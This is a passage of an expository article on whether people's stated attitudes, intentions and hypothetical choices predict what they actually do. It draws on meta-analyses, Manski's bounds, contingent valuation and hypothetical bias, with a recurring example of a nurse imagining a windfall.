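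| Review | What people reported | Evidence | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraus | Attitudes | 88 studies | 0.38 |
| Wallace and colleagues | Attitudes | 797 studies | 0.41 (at average difficulty and social pressure) |
| Glasman and Albarracín | Newly formed attitudes | 128 experimental conditions | 0.52 |
| Conner and Norman | Attitudes | 426 studies | 0.30 |
| Conner and Norman | Intentions | 465 studies | 0.42 |

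Habit accounts for part of these correlations. Somebody who went running last month probably likes running, intends to go again and does. When researchers control for past behaviour, the correlation falls from 0.30 to 0.14 for attitudes and from 0.42 to 0.22 for intentions. An adviser who already knows what a person usually does therefore learns less from asking about her attitudes and intentions. A windfall is an exception, because her past behaviour is little guide to how she will use it.

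Many studies also rely on people to report their own behaviour, so they partly measure whether people give consistent answers. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* (Conner and Norman, 2022) reports that intentions and people's sense of control over an act together explained 31% of the variation in self-reported behaviour, but only 20% of the variation in objectively measured behaviour. In *Behavior plan and the intention–behavior gap in physical activity* (2026), the correlation between attitudes and exercise was 0.28 with self-reports and 0.125 with objective measurement, although only two studies measured exercise objectively.

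To see what a correlation of 0.38 means for individuals, suppose that half of a group has a favourable attitude to an act and half performs it. Then 69% of the people with a favourable attitude act (50% plus half the correlation), as do 31% of the others (50% minus half the correlation). The likelihood ratio is 0.69 / 0.31, or about 2.2. With a correlation of 0.13, Kraus's figure for general attitudes, the ratio is about 1.3, and with 0.54, his figure for attitudes to the act itself, it is about 3.3. Rewording a question to match the act can therefore make a nearly uninformative answer useful, though many individual forecasts will still be wrong.

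Most real groups do not divide evenly, which can make the same correlation harder to use. Suppose 65% of workers say they would continue after a windfall and 85% would actually do so, which is close to the share in several surveys of winners. Suppose also that the two correlate at 0.4, though nobody has measured this. About 95% of those who said "continue" would then stay in work, but so would 66% of those who said "stop". A forecaster who took every answer at face value would be right about 74% of people, while one who ignored the answers and predicted that everybody would stay would be right about 85%. The answers are still useful, because 34% of those who said "stop" would leave, compared with 15% of all workers, but even people in that group are more likely to stay.

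### Why people do not do what they intend

An intention predicts behaviour well only if it lasts until the time to act. In studies of condom use that Ajzen and colleagues cite, intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 after one month but at only 0.12 after a year. Sheeran and two colleagues measured stability directly by asking students twice, five weeks apart, how much they intended to study over the winter vacation. Intentions correlated with the number of days students later reported studying at 0.58 among those whose intentions had stayed much the same, but at 0.08 among those whose intentions had shifted. Conner and Norman note in their 2022 article that seven studies of physical activity show a smaller difference in the same direction, with correlations of 0.60 for stable intentions and 0.27 for unstable ones.

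Conner and Norman use *intention strength* to mean how well an intention lasts, resists persuasion and guides what people do. They expect an intention to be stronger when a person is certain of it, thinks it important or sees it as a moral matter. In one study of eight precautions against Covid-19, such as wearing a face mask in public, people with strong intentions were more likely to follow through over two months. But this difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for how stable the intentions were, how much priority people gave them and whether they conflicted with other goals. Strong intentions seem to predict behaviour better mainly because people keep them and give them priority.

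An interviewer can easily check whether an answer is stable by asking the same question again a few months later. If the nurse has changed her mind, her first answer was poor evidence of what she would do. An unchanged answer is stronger evidence, but perhaps not by as much as the exercise studies suggest. People drop plans to exercise because they get tired, busy or ill. Nothing comparable happens to a plan for an imaginary windfall, so she could give the same answer for twenty years without it ever being tested.

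People rarely do something praiseworthy without intending to, but they often intend to and fail. For condom use, cancer screening and exercise, between 26% and 57% of those who intended to act did not. In the work question, "stop" may be less reliable than "continue", even though it is an intention not to do something, if failures to follow through come mainly from the effort involved. Exercise takes effort, but staying in a job usually takes almost none compared with resigning. A nurse who says she would stop has to hand in her notice, explain herself and find something else to do with her days.

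Intentions about health predict behaviour less well among people in deprived circumstances, perhaps because the same act takes them more time, money or effort. A system that inferred what people want only from their behaviour could mistake a lack of opportunity for a lack of interest.

None of these correlations shows that intentions cause behaviour, because a habit could produce both. To test this, Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments in which researchers had significantly strengthened the intentions of one randomly chosen group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 of a standard deviation and behaviour by 0.36. The typical treated person therefore scored higher than about 75% of untreated people on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour. Changed intentions may not explain all of the change in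 behaviour, since 15 other experiments that had little effect on intentions still changed behaviour by 0.20 of a standard deviation. If an assistant persuaded the nurse to want to retire, it would probably change her answers more than her behaviour.

Asking people when, where and how they will act has a larger effect. Across 94 samples, people who made such a plan did 0.65 standard deviations better at achieving their goals. Many people who had failed to act on an intention said they forgot. The effect of planning complicates measurement, because a detailed question about people's plans may prompt them to make one and so change the behaviour the researcher hoped to predict.

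### People who misjudge themselves

Forgetting and changed circumstances don't explain every wrong prediction. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"* (2000), Nicholas Epley and David Dunning asked Cornell University students about an upcoming charity daffodil sale. Of these students, 83% predicted they would buy at least one flower, but they thought only 56% of their fellow students would. After the sale, 43% said they had bought one. The students had predicted other people's behaviour more accurately than their own. They seem to have based predictions about themselves on their good intentions, and predictions about others on what people are usually like.

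Kerry Kawakami and colleagues compared people's predicted and actual reactions to racism in *Mispredicting Affective and Behavioral Responses to Racism* (2009). They put students who were not black in a room with a black student and a white student, both working for the researchers. The black student bumped the white student's knee on the way out, and in some versions the white student then made a racist remark. Other students only read about the scene or watched a video of it, and predicted how they would react. These students expected to be very upset, and most said they would choose the black student as their partner for the next task. The students who had been in the room showed little distress, and most chose the white student.

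The students who made predictions were probably sincere. They were thinking about racism in general, while the students in the room also had to deal with the awkwardness of the moment. Although the predictions were inaccurate, they may have been good evidence of what the predictors thought was right.

### The best a forecaster can do with yes or no

In *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior*, the economist Charles Manski (1989) asked how much a forecaster could learn from a yes-or-no answer if people knew themselves as well as anybody can. He supposed that each person knows her true chance of acting, given everything she can know on the day of the survey, and says "yes" exactly when that chance is at least one half. She may still do something else, because she cannot foresee an illness or a job offer.

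Let *p* be the share of people who say yes. Each of them has a chance of acting between 1/2 and 1, so in a large group between half and all of them will act. Each person who says no has a chance between 0 and 1/2, so between none and half of that group will act. Adding the two groups together gives the limits for the whole population:

lowest share who act = *p* × 1/2 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*/2

highest share who act = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1/2 = (1 + *p*)/2

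If 65% say they would continue working, the share who would do so lies between 32.5% and 82.5%. A higher stated share *p* moves this interval up but doesn't narrow it, because its width is always (1 + *p*)/2 − *p*/2 = 1/2. Before a person answers, her chance of continuing could be anything from 0 to 1. Either answer rules out half of that range, so half of it also remains on average across the population.

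In Manski's simplest example, everyone in a population has a 51% chance of acting. Asked whether they will act, all of them say yes, and about half do. The gap between stated intentions and behaviour is 49 points, although nobody lied or made a mistake. Demographers had missed this possibility. In a 1970 survey, 40.5% of women said they intended to have more children, and 34% had a child in the next five years. The researchers thought the difference needed explaining, but by Manski's reasoning any share from about 20% to 70% would have been compatible with perfect self-knowledge.

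In the daffodil sale, 83% of students said they would buy a flower, so the limits are 41.5% and 91.5%, and the 43% who bought one fall just inside them. The same result could have occurred without self-flattery if most students thought they were slightly more likely than not to buy one. Epley and Dunning's case for self-flattery is stronger in another of their experiments, where students overestimated how much money they would give to charity, because students predicting an amount don't have to reduce their uncertainty to a yes or no.

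In most surveys of winners, 85% or more kept working, which is slightly above the upper limit of 82.5% for the work question. The winners were not the workers who answered that question, and most had won less than it implies, so the difference does not show that workers misjudge themselves.

Manski also checked his limits against surveys that followed the same people over time. In the autumn of 1973, Americans from the high-school class of 1972 said what they expected to be doing a year later. Of the men who expected to have a job, 80% had one, compared with 42% of the men who did not expect to have one. Both figures fit the theory. The published counts imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 and a correlation of a little under 0.4, close to the averages in the psychologists' reviews. So a correlation of this size can arise even when people's answers are consistent with the best case.

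Other answers fell outside the limits. Only about 16% of those who expected to take vocational courses took any, though at least half would have if they had known their own chances perfectly. Of the women who said in 1970 that they intended to have their next child within two years, 41% did. The limits assume that unexpected events affect people mostly independently. If a recession put thousands of people out of work in the same month, the share with jobs could fall outside the limits even if each person had known her own chances. But Manski could not think of an obvious event that would have kept so many people out of vocational courses in 1974.

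### Asking for a probability

The interval is so wide because a person with a 51% chance of acting and a person with a 99% chance both say yes. Asking people for their chance of acting would distinguish the two. If people know their chances and report them, the average report equals the share who can be expected to act, and the interval shrinks to a single point. In Manski's example everybody would answer "51%", and the forecast would be right. Juster (1966), in *Predictions Based on Consumer Surveys*, had already suggested forecasting purchases from the average of people's stated purchase probabilities, and argued that this average drew on information that surveys of buying intentions could not obtain.

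Rough answers also help. If respondents choose from four options that divide the range from 0 to 100% at 25%, 50% and 75%, each answer falls within a known range 25 percentage points wide, and so does the average across all respondents. Ten equal steps would narrow that range to 10 points. In *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes*, Das, Dominitz and van Soest worked out limits for questions with several ordered answers and applied them to households' predictions of their own incomes.

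These calculations require the researcher to know where respondents draw the lines between options. For example, the US Current Population Survey asked women whether they expected more children and let them answer "uncertain". One woman might choose that answer for any chance between 10% and 90%, and another only if she thought the odds were about even. A numerical probability is less ambiguous, but when Manski wrote, survey researchers seldom asked for one because they believed that people could not answer sensibly. He saw no clear evidence for this belief. Economists have used probability questions much more since the early 1990s.

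Asking people for a probability does not correct their mistakes about themselves. A student who is sure she will buy flowers will put her chance at 95%, and she may be as wrong as if she had said yes. But a researcher who has records of what people did can adjust for such errors. If only 60% of those who report an 80% chance go on to act, the researcher should treat the next report of 80% as 60%. For the nurse, this would require records of people who estimated their chance of staying in work and later came into money.

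## When do hypothetical choices match real ones?

Economists have a lot of data comparing what people say they would do with what they actually do, because they can ask one group what they would pay for something and make another group actually pay for it. They began collecting this data because governments have to weigh things like clean rivers and rare birds against money, and these have no market price.

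### From choices to a money value

*Contingent valuation* is a survey method for finding out what people would give up for something with no market price. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, describes how a good survey works. Respondents first read about a problem and a plan the government is considering, such as escort tugs to keep oil tankers off the rocks. They then learn what the plan would cost their household, usually through a tax or utility bill that everyone would have to pay if the plan went ahead. Finally, they say whether they support the plan at that cost.

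Researchers randomly vary the cost they give each respondent. The share in favour should fall as the cost rises, and the cost at which half are in favour is the median willingness to pay. Researchers also ask questions to check whether respondents believed the description. These surveys require a lot of explanation. One well-known questionnaire had 39 pages, plus 24 pages of maps, photographs, show cards and figures.

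A choice experiment estimates a money value differently. In an invented example, researchers ask a large group of nurses to choose between two jobs. Neither allows part-time work, but one pays $2,000 a year more, and 60% of the nurses pick it, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In a second pair, the pay is the same but only one job allows part-time work, and 69% pick that one, which is odds of about 2.25 to 1.

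Under the choice formula that reward models also use, the difference in value between two options is the natural logarithm of the odds:

value of $2,000 = ln 1.5 = 0.405

value of the part-time option = ln 2.25 = 0.811

The part-time option is worth twice as much as $2,000, so the nurses would on average give up $4,000 a year for it. A researcher can check this by asking them to choose between a job with the option and one without it that pays $4,000 more, since they should split evenly. Real choice experiments vary several attributes at once, and a computer finds the weights that best fit all the answers. Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight of a dollar then gives the attribute's value in dollars. These values are averages, so a nurse with small children might give up $15,000 for the part-time option while her colleague would give up nothing.

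### How much people overstate

Researchers usually express hypothetical bias as the average amount people say they would pay divided by the average amount others actually pay. A ratio of 1 means no bias. In a typical experiment, one group of students knows they will have to pay, while the researchers repeatedly tell another group that the question is purely hypothetical.

In 2001 John List and Craig Gallet combined 29 studies and found that people overstated values in hypothetical choices by a factor of about three on average. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues found a median ratio of hypothetical to real values of only 1.35, and Carson points out that a few very large ratios pulled their mean above it. The two results are compatible because very large ratios raise the mean much more than the median. If five studies found ratios of 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 10, the mean would be about 3 and the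 median 1.4.

People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do. Across 462 comparisons from 87 studies, *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) found a mean ratio of hypothetical to real payments of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. Kanya and colleagues (2019) reviewed 159 comparisons, in which the ratio of average payments ranged from 0.7 to 11.8, with a simple average of 3.2 and a pooled estimate of 1.79. The bias seems smaller for ordinary consumer goods, at about 21% in the meta-analysis *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*.

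Suppose the nurse says she would give up $3,000 a year for the right to work part-time. Dividing by the mean ratio of 2.11 puts the true figure at about $1,400, while dividing by the median of 1.41 puts it at about $2,100. The median is the better guide to a typical case, since dividing by 2.11 would overcorrect in more than half of the comparisons. But neither number is reliable for one person. One comparison in ten had a ratio above roughly 4, and all these ratios compare group averages, so we can't tell from them which people exaggerate.

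Reviewers disagree about whether the type of good, private or public, predicts how large hypothetical bias will be. Atozou and colleagues summarise six earlier meta-analyses. List and Gallet found significantly less bias for private goods, as did Murphy and colleagues, while a 2017 review by Foster and Burrows found significantly more. In Atozou and colleagues' own data, the median bias is almost the same for both, at 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones. *Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) drew on 131 studies, more than any of the other reviews, and found more bias for public goods.

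The bias may also not carry over from payments to other choices. A respondent who says she would pay for something gets the pleasure of supporting it without the expense. Saying she would keep working after a windfall offers no similar benefit, and American workers were less likely to say they would keep working than winners were to actually do so.

### The Exxon Valdez and the argument that followed

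In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Prince William Sound, Alaska. Economists on Exxon's side later put the direct losses from cancelled recreation there at $4 million. The state of Alaska paid for a contingent valuation survey, which Carson helped run. It estimated that Americans would pay about $3 billion to prevent a similar spill. Nearly all of the difference was *passive use value*, the value people place on a wild area they never expect to visit. People's purchases don't reveal this value, so researchers have to ask about it.

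Alaska showed Exxon the results, and the two sides settled out of court. By Carson's account, Exxon spent about $2 billion on response and restoration and $1 billion on damages to natural resources. The company then held a conference on research it had sponsored, which concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable. The US government responded by appointing a panel under the Nobel laureates Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. Economists call it the NOAA panel, after the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. In 1993 the panel concluded that well-run surveys could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process".

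Many participants had worked for one side or the other. For decades, Carson has done such studies for governments. According to *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, the economists Jerry Hausman and Peter Diamond and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman were among those who testified before the panel on behalf of oil and chemical companies.

The panel's main addition to existing practice was a test of whether people would pay more for a larger benefit. Critics suspected that respondents had a rough sum in mind for good causes and offered it whatever the question was. Their favourite example was a survey in a shopping mall, where people offered about the same amount to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from oil. If the answers measured the value of the birds, people should have offered at least somewhat more to save a hundred times as many.

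Carson replies that the questionnaire also described the birds as a share of their population: "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". Someone who cares about the species' survival could reasonably offer the same amount for all three. Michael Hanemann later repeated the survey with 1% and 10% of the population at risk, and people offered significantly more for the larger share. The original result is therefore weaker evidence that people invented their answers than it first appears.

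Carson also found 30 tests in which people offered significantly more for a larger good. In two large in-person surveys, one about a pesticide off Los Angeles and one about an Australian conservation zone, respondents offered nearly twice as much for the larger good. These results refute the claim that respondents always ignore size, but researchers still disagree about whether they respond enough. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, dispute a rival group's reading of what the panel required.

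Hausman (2012) makes the opposing case in *Contingent Valuation*, published in the same journal issue as Carson's defence. He lists three lasting problems: people overstate what they would pay, they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers barely respond to the size of the good. He thinks respondents are often "inventing their answers on the fly".

Hausman wants surveys to pass an adding-up test, which checks whether people's stated values are consistent. One group says what it would pay to save Prince William Sound. A second group is told that this sound is already safe and says what it would pay to save another, a fictional one he calls Prince Andrew Sound. A third group says what it would pay to save both. If people have consistent values, the first two amounts should add up to the third. Hausman expects their sum to be far larger. Until surveys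 routinely pass the test, he would give them no weight in public decisions.

Carson answers that shoppers fail such tests too. In one experiment, students' valuations of coffee and pizza did not add up, though they knew both products well. The gap between buying and selling prices also appears in real markets. The inconsistency therefore isn't limited to hypothetical questions, but that doesn't make the survey totals right. If real purchases are also inconsistent, they are a less reliable standard for judging the surveys.

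Carson's better evidence comes from goods that people use, where researchers can compare survey answers with behaviour. For a fishing site, for example, economists estimate the value of a visit from how far people travel and what the journey costs. Carson and three colleagues collected 616 comparisons between survey and behavioural estimates from 83 studies. The survey estimates averaged 89% of the behavioural ones, with a median of 75%, and the two correlated at 0.78. On average, then, surveys gave lower values than behaviour, the reverse of hypothetical bias. Carson concedes that researchers tend to publish ratios that are either close to 1 or very large, which makes any average suspect.

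The Alaska dispute was about passive use value, which made up almost all of the $3 billion. Unlike with fishing trips, there is no behaviour to compare with the survey answers. Carson argues that ignoring the surveys amounts to valuing the loss at zero, which is almost certainly wrong. He is right, but this shows only that the true figure is above zero, and a court needs to know how far above. The argument continues. Whitehead (2024) replied to critics who had accused him of 12 mistakes over an adding-up test, correcting one and defending the rest as mostly standard practice.

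### When the truth is the best answer

Hypothetical bias puzzled some economists because theory had predicted the opposite. In 1954 Paul Samuelson warned that people would pretend to care less about a public good than they did, hoping that others would pay for it. Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that respondents can either overstate or understate how much they value a good, depending on what they think their answers will lead to.

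Take a yes-or-no question about a plan that everyone would have to pay for. Let *v* be what the plan is worth to a respondent and *c* what it would cost her. She thinks that a yes from her would raise the chance of the plan going ahead by some small amount *d*. Her expected gain from saying yes is

*d* × (*v* − *c*).

This is positive only when the plan is worth more to her than it costs, so she should say yes in exactly those cases. This holds for any *d* above zero. The question is then incentive-compatible, and she has the same reasons for her answer as in a binding vote. Carson adds that the authorities must be able to make people pay, and that the offer must be take-it-or-leave-it, with no effect on later offers.

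If the payment is voluntary, she should say yes even if she would never pay *c*. Saying yes to a charity's survey makes a fundraising campaign more likely, but she need not give anything when it comes, so her expected gain is up to *d* × *v* with no cost to subtract. Surveys about new products have the same flaw, because a yes helps bring the product to the shops and she can decide later whether to buy it. For a product already on sale, she has the opposite incentive, since appearing reluctant might bring the price down. Carson reports that surveys tend to err in each of these directions, as the theory predicts.

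A hospital could make the same mistake with its staff. It might ask nurses whether they would work part-time for lower pay. A nurse who might want that option some day should say yes, because her answer makes the offer more likely and doesn't commit her to anything. But if the hospital holds a vote on giving everyone the option and cutting everyone's pay by 4%, she should vote yes only if the option is worth at least 4% of her pay to her.

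The nurse's answer to the windfall question won't affect whether she receives a fortune, so *d* is zero and the formula gives her no reason to prefer any answer. She may tell the truth out of honesty, or say whatever sounds respectable or ends the interview soonest. Even a question with real consequences protects only against strategic answers. If *d* is tiny, the truth is her best answer by only a tiny margin, so she has little reason to think hard about the question.

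### Remedies for hypothetical bias

Researchers have tried several ways to bring answers closer to real payments. The simplest is *cheap talk*, in which they warn respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay and ask them not to. In a *certainty follow-up*, researchers ask those who said yes how sure they are and count the unsure ones as no. Another approach is to stress to respondents that the results will influence a real decision.

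Penn and Hu's 2018 review found that all three remedies were associated with less bias, as were choice experiments. The raw figures from Atozou and colleagues suggest a large effect. The median ratio was 1.58 in comparisons without a remedy and 1.08 in those with one, and the means were 2.52 and 1.42. Some of this difference may be because the studies that used remedies were often newer and may have been better in other ways.

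Warnings do not always reduce hypothetical bias. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warnings are more effective for public goods, when combined with other remedies or a reminder of the respondent's budget, and when the bias is large to begin with. Some studies that found no effect may therefore have had little bias to remove.

A remedy can also correct the average without making individual answers more accurate. Counting unsure yes answers as no lowers the total number of yes answers, and if that total was too high, the change will probably bring it closer to the truth even if the wrong people's answers were changed. To check whether the right answers were changed, researchers would need to know whether the unsure respondents are the ones who refuse to pay. There is some reason to expect this because, as Manski noted, people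 who are barely more likely than not to act can still answer yes.

Researchers can check these surveys against binding votes, which also serve as a model for writing them. In a few American cases, researchers have asked a survey question in nearly the same words as a ballot proposition. Carson reports that the results came close to the actual vote, and that they understated support when the analysts counted "don't know" as no. Voters in these cases had heard the arguments and were about to vote on the proposition, so the survey question was barely hypothetical.

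### Three tests against real choices

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held secret ballots on whether to give individual immigrants citizenship. Before each vote, residents received a leaflet describing the applicant. Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto recognised in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (2015) that these votes were almost a choice experiment with real consequences. In 2014 they recruited 1,979 citizens from the same municipalities and asked them to judge invented applicants, who varied in the attributes listed on the leaflets, such as age, education, language skills and country of origin. The analysis covered people who said they had taken part in the real votes.

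An applicant's origin had mattered most in those votes. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were rejected 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar applicants from the Netherlands. This was a hard test for a survey, because respondents might have hidden a prejudice that they could express in a secret ballot. But respondents who saw two applicants side by side in a table, and could accept or reject each, showed almost exactly the same penalty. Across 21 effects of this kind, their answers differed from the real votes by 2 percentage points on average and 9 at most.

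Other formats matched real choices less well. Some respondents read a short paragraph about one applicant at a time. This format was the closest to the leaflets, but the answers showed no clear penalty for origin, probably because respondents weren't paying attention. In this group 72% accepted every applicant, compared with 56% of those who saw pairs in a table, and accepting everyone doesn't show which attributes matter to a respondent. Comparing applicants directly seems to make people read more carefully.

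Even the best format underestimated the rejection rate, implying that 21% of the actual applicants would be turned down when the real figure was 37%. The respondents gave the right relative weights to the attributes but accepted too many applicants, either from politeness or because accepting everyone was the easiest way to finish. Similarly, a choice experiment might correctly show that the nurse cares more about her hours than her pay, but still give a poor estimate of whether she will resign.

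Hainmueller and colleagues also ran a version with students and staff at a university in Zurich, and its estimates differed from the real effects by as much as 28 points. These respondents did not penalize Turkish or Yugoslav applicants. They may have described their own views accurately, but they weren't the people who had voted.

For the second test, Wiswall and Zafar (2016), in *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender*, gave 247 New York University students 16 sets of three imaginary jobs. The jobs differed only in pay, hours, the risk of dismissal and a few other features. Students gave the percentage chance that they would take each job at age 30. Nearly nine in ten answers were neither 0 nor 100, so most students expressed some doubt.

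The researchers used these answers to estimate how much salary each student would give up for each feature. On average, the women would give up 7.3% of their pay for the option of working part-time, and the men 1%. Women also appeared willing to give up more than 1% of their salary for a bonus worth 1% of it, an odd result that the researchers attributed to a few extreme answers.

About four years later, the researchers surveyed some of the students again, and 59 of those who replied had jobs. Students who had placed more value on a feature tended to have more of it in their work. All six relationships they tested were in the expected direction, and four were statistically significant at the 10% level. Students whose dislike of long hours was one standard deviation stronger worked 4.1 fewer hours a week on average. The standard deviation of hours was 14.8, which implies a correlation of about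 0.28, a little below the average for attitudes in general.

This correlation is respectable for answers about imaginary jobs from people who were still at college. But the sample is small, and the correlation could arise partly because women who preferred flexible jobs also ended up in them for other reasons. A higher correlation might also have been impossible, since graduates can take only the jobs that employers offer them. This is why Wiswall and Zafar used imaginary jobs. Employment records don't show whether a woman took a badly paid part-time job because she wanted the hours or because she had no better offer.

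The third test, reported in *The Preference Survey Module* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2016), measured the patience, trust, generosity, appetite for risk, and readiness to repay kindness and punish unfairness of 409 students at the University of Bonn. The students played games for small sums of real money and answered questions about the same traits a week before or after. For each trait, the researchers tried about 30 questions and kept the pair that best predicted what people did in the games.

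Correlations between predictions from these pairs and the paid choices ranged from 0.37 for punishing unfairness to 0.67 for trust. The best single question was usually a hypothetical version of the game itself, as the matching rule would suggest. Students were also asked how much of an imagined €1,000 lottery windfall they would give to charity, and their answers correlated at 0.39 with their laboratory donations. A general question about how willing they were to share did almost as well, at 0.38.

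Picking the best of many questions overstates how well they predict, because some will do well by luck. When the researchers tried the questions on another 80 students, the correlation was still 0.59 for patience but dropped to 0.26 for trust. Paid choices are an imperfect standard too. Falk and colleagues had 44 people play the same games twice, a week apart. To measure how closely the two rounds matched, they reported 0.35 for risk and 0.42 for generosity, but the paper is unclear about whether these figures are correlations or their squares. If they are correlations, a student's answers predicted her paid choices about as well as her own earlier choices did. If they are squares, the two rounds correlated at about 0.59 and 0.65, and the questions did noticeably worse than a repeat of the game.

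### Moral choices

People may care more about how their answers make them look when a choice is moral, and researchers can seldom test such choices with real consequences. Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues did so in *What We Say and What We Do* (2012). Volunteers could keep money and let another person receive painful electric shocks, or give up money to spare that person. Those who only imagined the choice were much less willing to profit from the shocks than those who faced it for real.

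In a second study, as researchers gave people more detail about an imagined choice, their answers moved closer to what people did when the choice was real. Given only a bare description, people seem to have filled in the scene themselves, and they gave too little weight to the money. The nurse may be making the same mistake if she pictures a windfall only as "enough to live on". Telling her what her monthly income would be and what her next night shift would involve might bring her answer closer to what she would do.

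Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets staged a real version of the trolley problem in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (2018). In the original problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. In the experiment, a machine would shock five mice unless the participant pressed a button to shock a single mouse instead. The shocks were fake, but participants did not know that. Of those who faced the real mice, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of a separate group who only imagined the situation.

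The participants' earlier answers to a set of standard dilemmas did not predict who would press the button. This is weaker evidence against hypothetical choices than it seems, because a person can refuse to sacrifice a human being and still be willing to shock a mouse. Comparing real and imaginary mice is fairer, and the majority made the same choice in both groups, though it was smaller when the mice were imaginary. The Moral Machine, a large online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash, has no real choices to compare with its answers.

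People sometimes describe themselves as better than they are, and sometimes as arguably worse. In the shock study they overstated how much money they would give up to spare someone else, and the Swiss respondents were kinder to applicants than the voters had been. But in the mouse study they understated their readiness to cause a small harm to prevent a larger one, which many people would regard as the better choice. In both laboratory studies they seem to have underrated the most vivid part of the real situation, which was the cash in the first and the five animals in the second. An adviser therefore can't correct every answer by assuming the person is a little more selfish than she says.

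### Conditions that help or harm accuracy

The table includes two findings from research on attitudes, because studies of payments say little about familiarity or social pressure.

| Condition | Effect on accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Helps. Students' ratings of puzzles predicted their choices better if they had already tried them. | Regan and Fazio |
| Concreteness | Helps. More detail about the situation moved imagined choices towards real ones. | FeldmanHall and colleagues |
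| Visible trade-offs | Help. People who compared two applicants in a table came within 2 points of the real effects on average, while those who read about one at a time missed the penalty for origin. | Hainmueller and colleagues |
| Consequences | Help if everyone would have to pay. If payment is voluntary, they encourage people to overstate. | Carson |
| Social pressure | Harms. Attitudes predict an act less well when people feel pressure to perform it. | Wallace and colleagues |
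| Respondents unlike the people who will choose | Harm. Answers from a university sample missed the real effects by up to 28 points. | Hainmueller and colleagues |

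## Do people know what they would want?

Economists who compare survey answers with real choices assume that each person already has a preference that the survey can measure. Some people may have no settled view until an interviewer asks for one. Even people who know exactly what they want may be disappointed when they get it.

### Opinions that change between interviews

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), by the political scientist Philip Converse, drew on interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions about public policy in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

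People might simply have been changing their minds. In that case, answers given four years apart should have differed more than answers given two years apart. On whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, they did not. Converse concluded that a minority held a fixed opinion on this question, and that nearly everybody else answered more or less at random. If *s* is the share with a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is

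*s* + (1 − *s*)/2,

because half of the people answering at random match by luck. If the same model held for a typical question, setting this equal to 13/20 would give *s* = 0.3, so seven respondents in ten would have had no real opinion.

Christopher Achen pointed out in 1975 that such figures could also arise if people's opinions were perfectly steady but the questions measured them badly. Somebody mildly in favour of public housing might interpret a vague question one way in 1956 and another in 1958. When Achen estimated and removed this measurement error, the underlying opinions looked much more stable. He also reasoned that if the instability came from people without opinions, educated and politically interested respondents should have been far steadier than the rest, but they were only slightly steadier.

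Random error shrinks when a researcher averages several questions on the same subject. If answers to one question correlate at 0.4 from one interview to the next, the average of ten equally good questions should correlate at

10 × 0.4 / (1 + 9 × 0.4) = 0.87.

Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder reported in 2008 that Americans' policy opinions looked far more stable when measured with many questions combined than with a single question. Most people therefore seem to have general leanings, but a single answer can be a poor guide to those leanings.

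Some of the error probably comes from the respondent rather than the question. John Zaller argues that people hold many conflicting considerations and answer from whichever ones come to mind. The nurse might think of her colleagues when asked on Tuesday, and of her sore knees when asked on Friday after a night shift. The average of her answers over several months could be quite steady even if she has never weighed one against the other.

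### When choices and prices disagree

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found a more awkward kind of inconsistency in 1971. They asked people to compare pairs of bets with almost the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs are

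safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

Given a choice between a safer bet and a long shot, many people chose the safer bet. But when they later had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they asked more for the long shot. Of 173 participants, 127 did this every time they had chosen the safer bet.

This pattern could cost a person money. Suppose she prefers the safer bet but values it at $4 and the long shot at $6, and is willing to trade at those prices. A dealer sells her the long shot for $6, swaps it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and then buys the safer bet from her for $4. She ends up with neither bet and $2 less than she started with.

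Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people setting a price start from the amount they could win, here $16, and don't lower it enough to account for the poor odds. When people choose between bets, the odds matter more to them. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from careless answers or some flaw in the experiment, and tried in 1979 to eliminate it. The effect persisted when people played for real money, and none of the other explanations they tested accounted for it. Lichtenstein and Slovic had also found it among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

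Many psychologists now think that people *construct* preferences like these when somebody asks, using whatever the question makes prominent. This would not make every preference arbitrary, since the two bets are close in value and nobody reverses between winning $4 and losing it. People can also learn to be consistent. In 1990 Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu acted as the dealer and took money from people who reversed, and after a few rounds the reversals largely stopped.

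But people don't get to practise coming into a fortune. If an adviser asks the nurse to choose between two lives, and then asks what income would make her accept each, money may weigh more in her second answer. She could sincerely rank the lives one way when she chooses and the opposite way when she names incomes, and have no further preference that determines which ranking is right.

### Giving people cover

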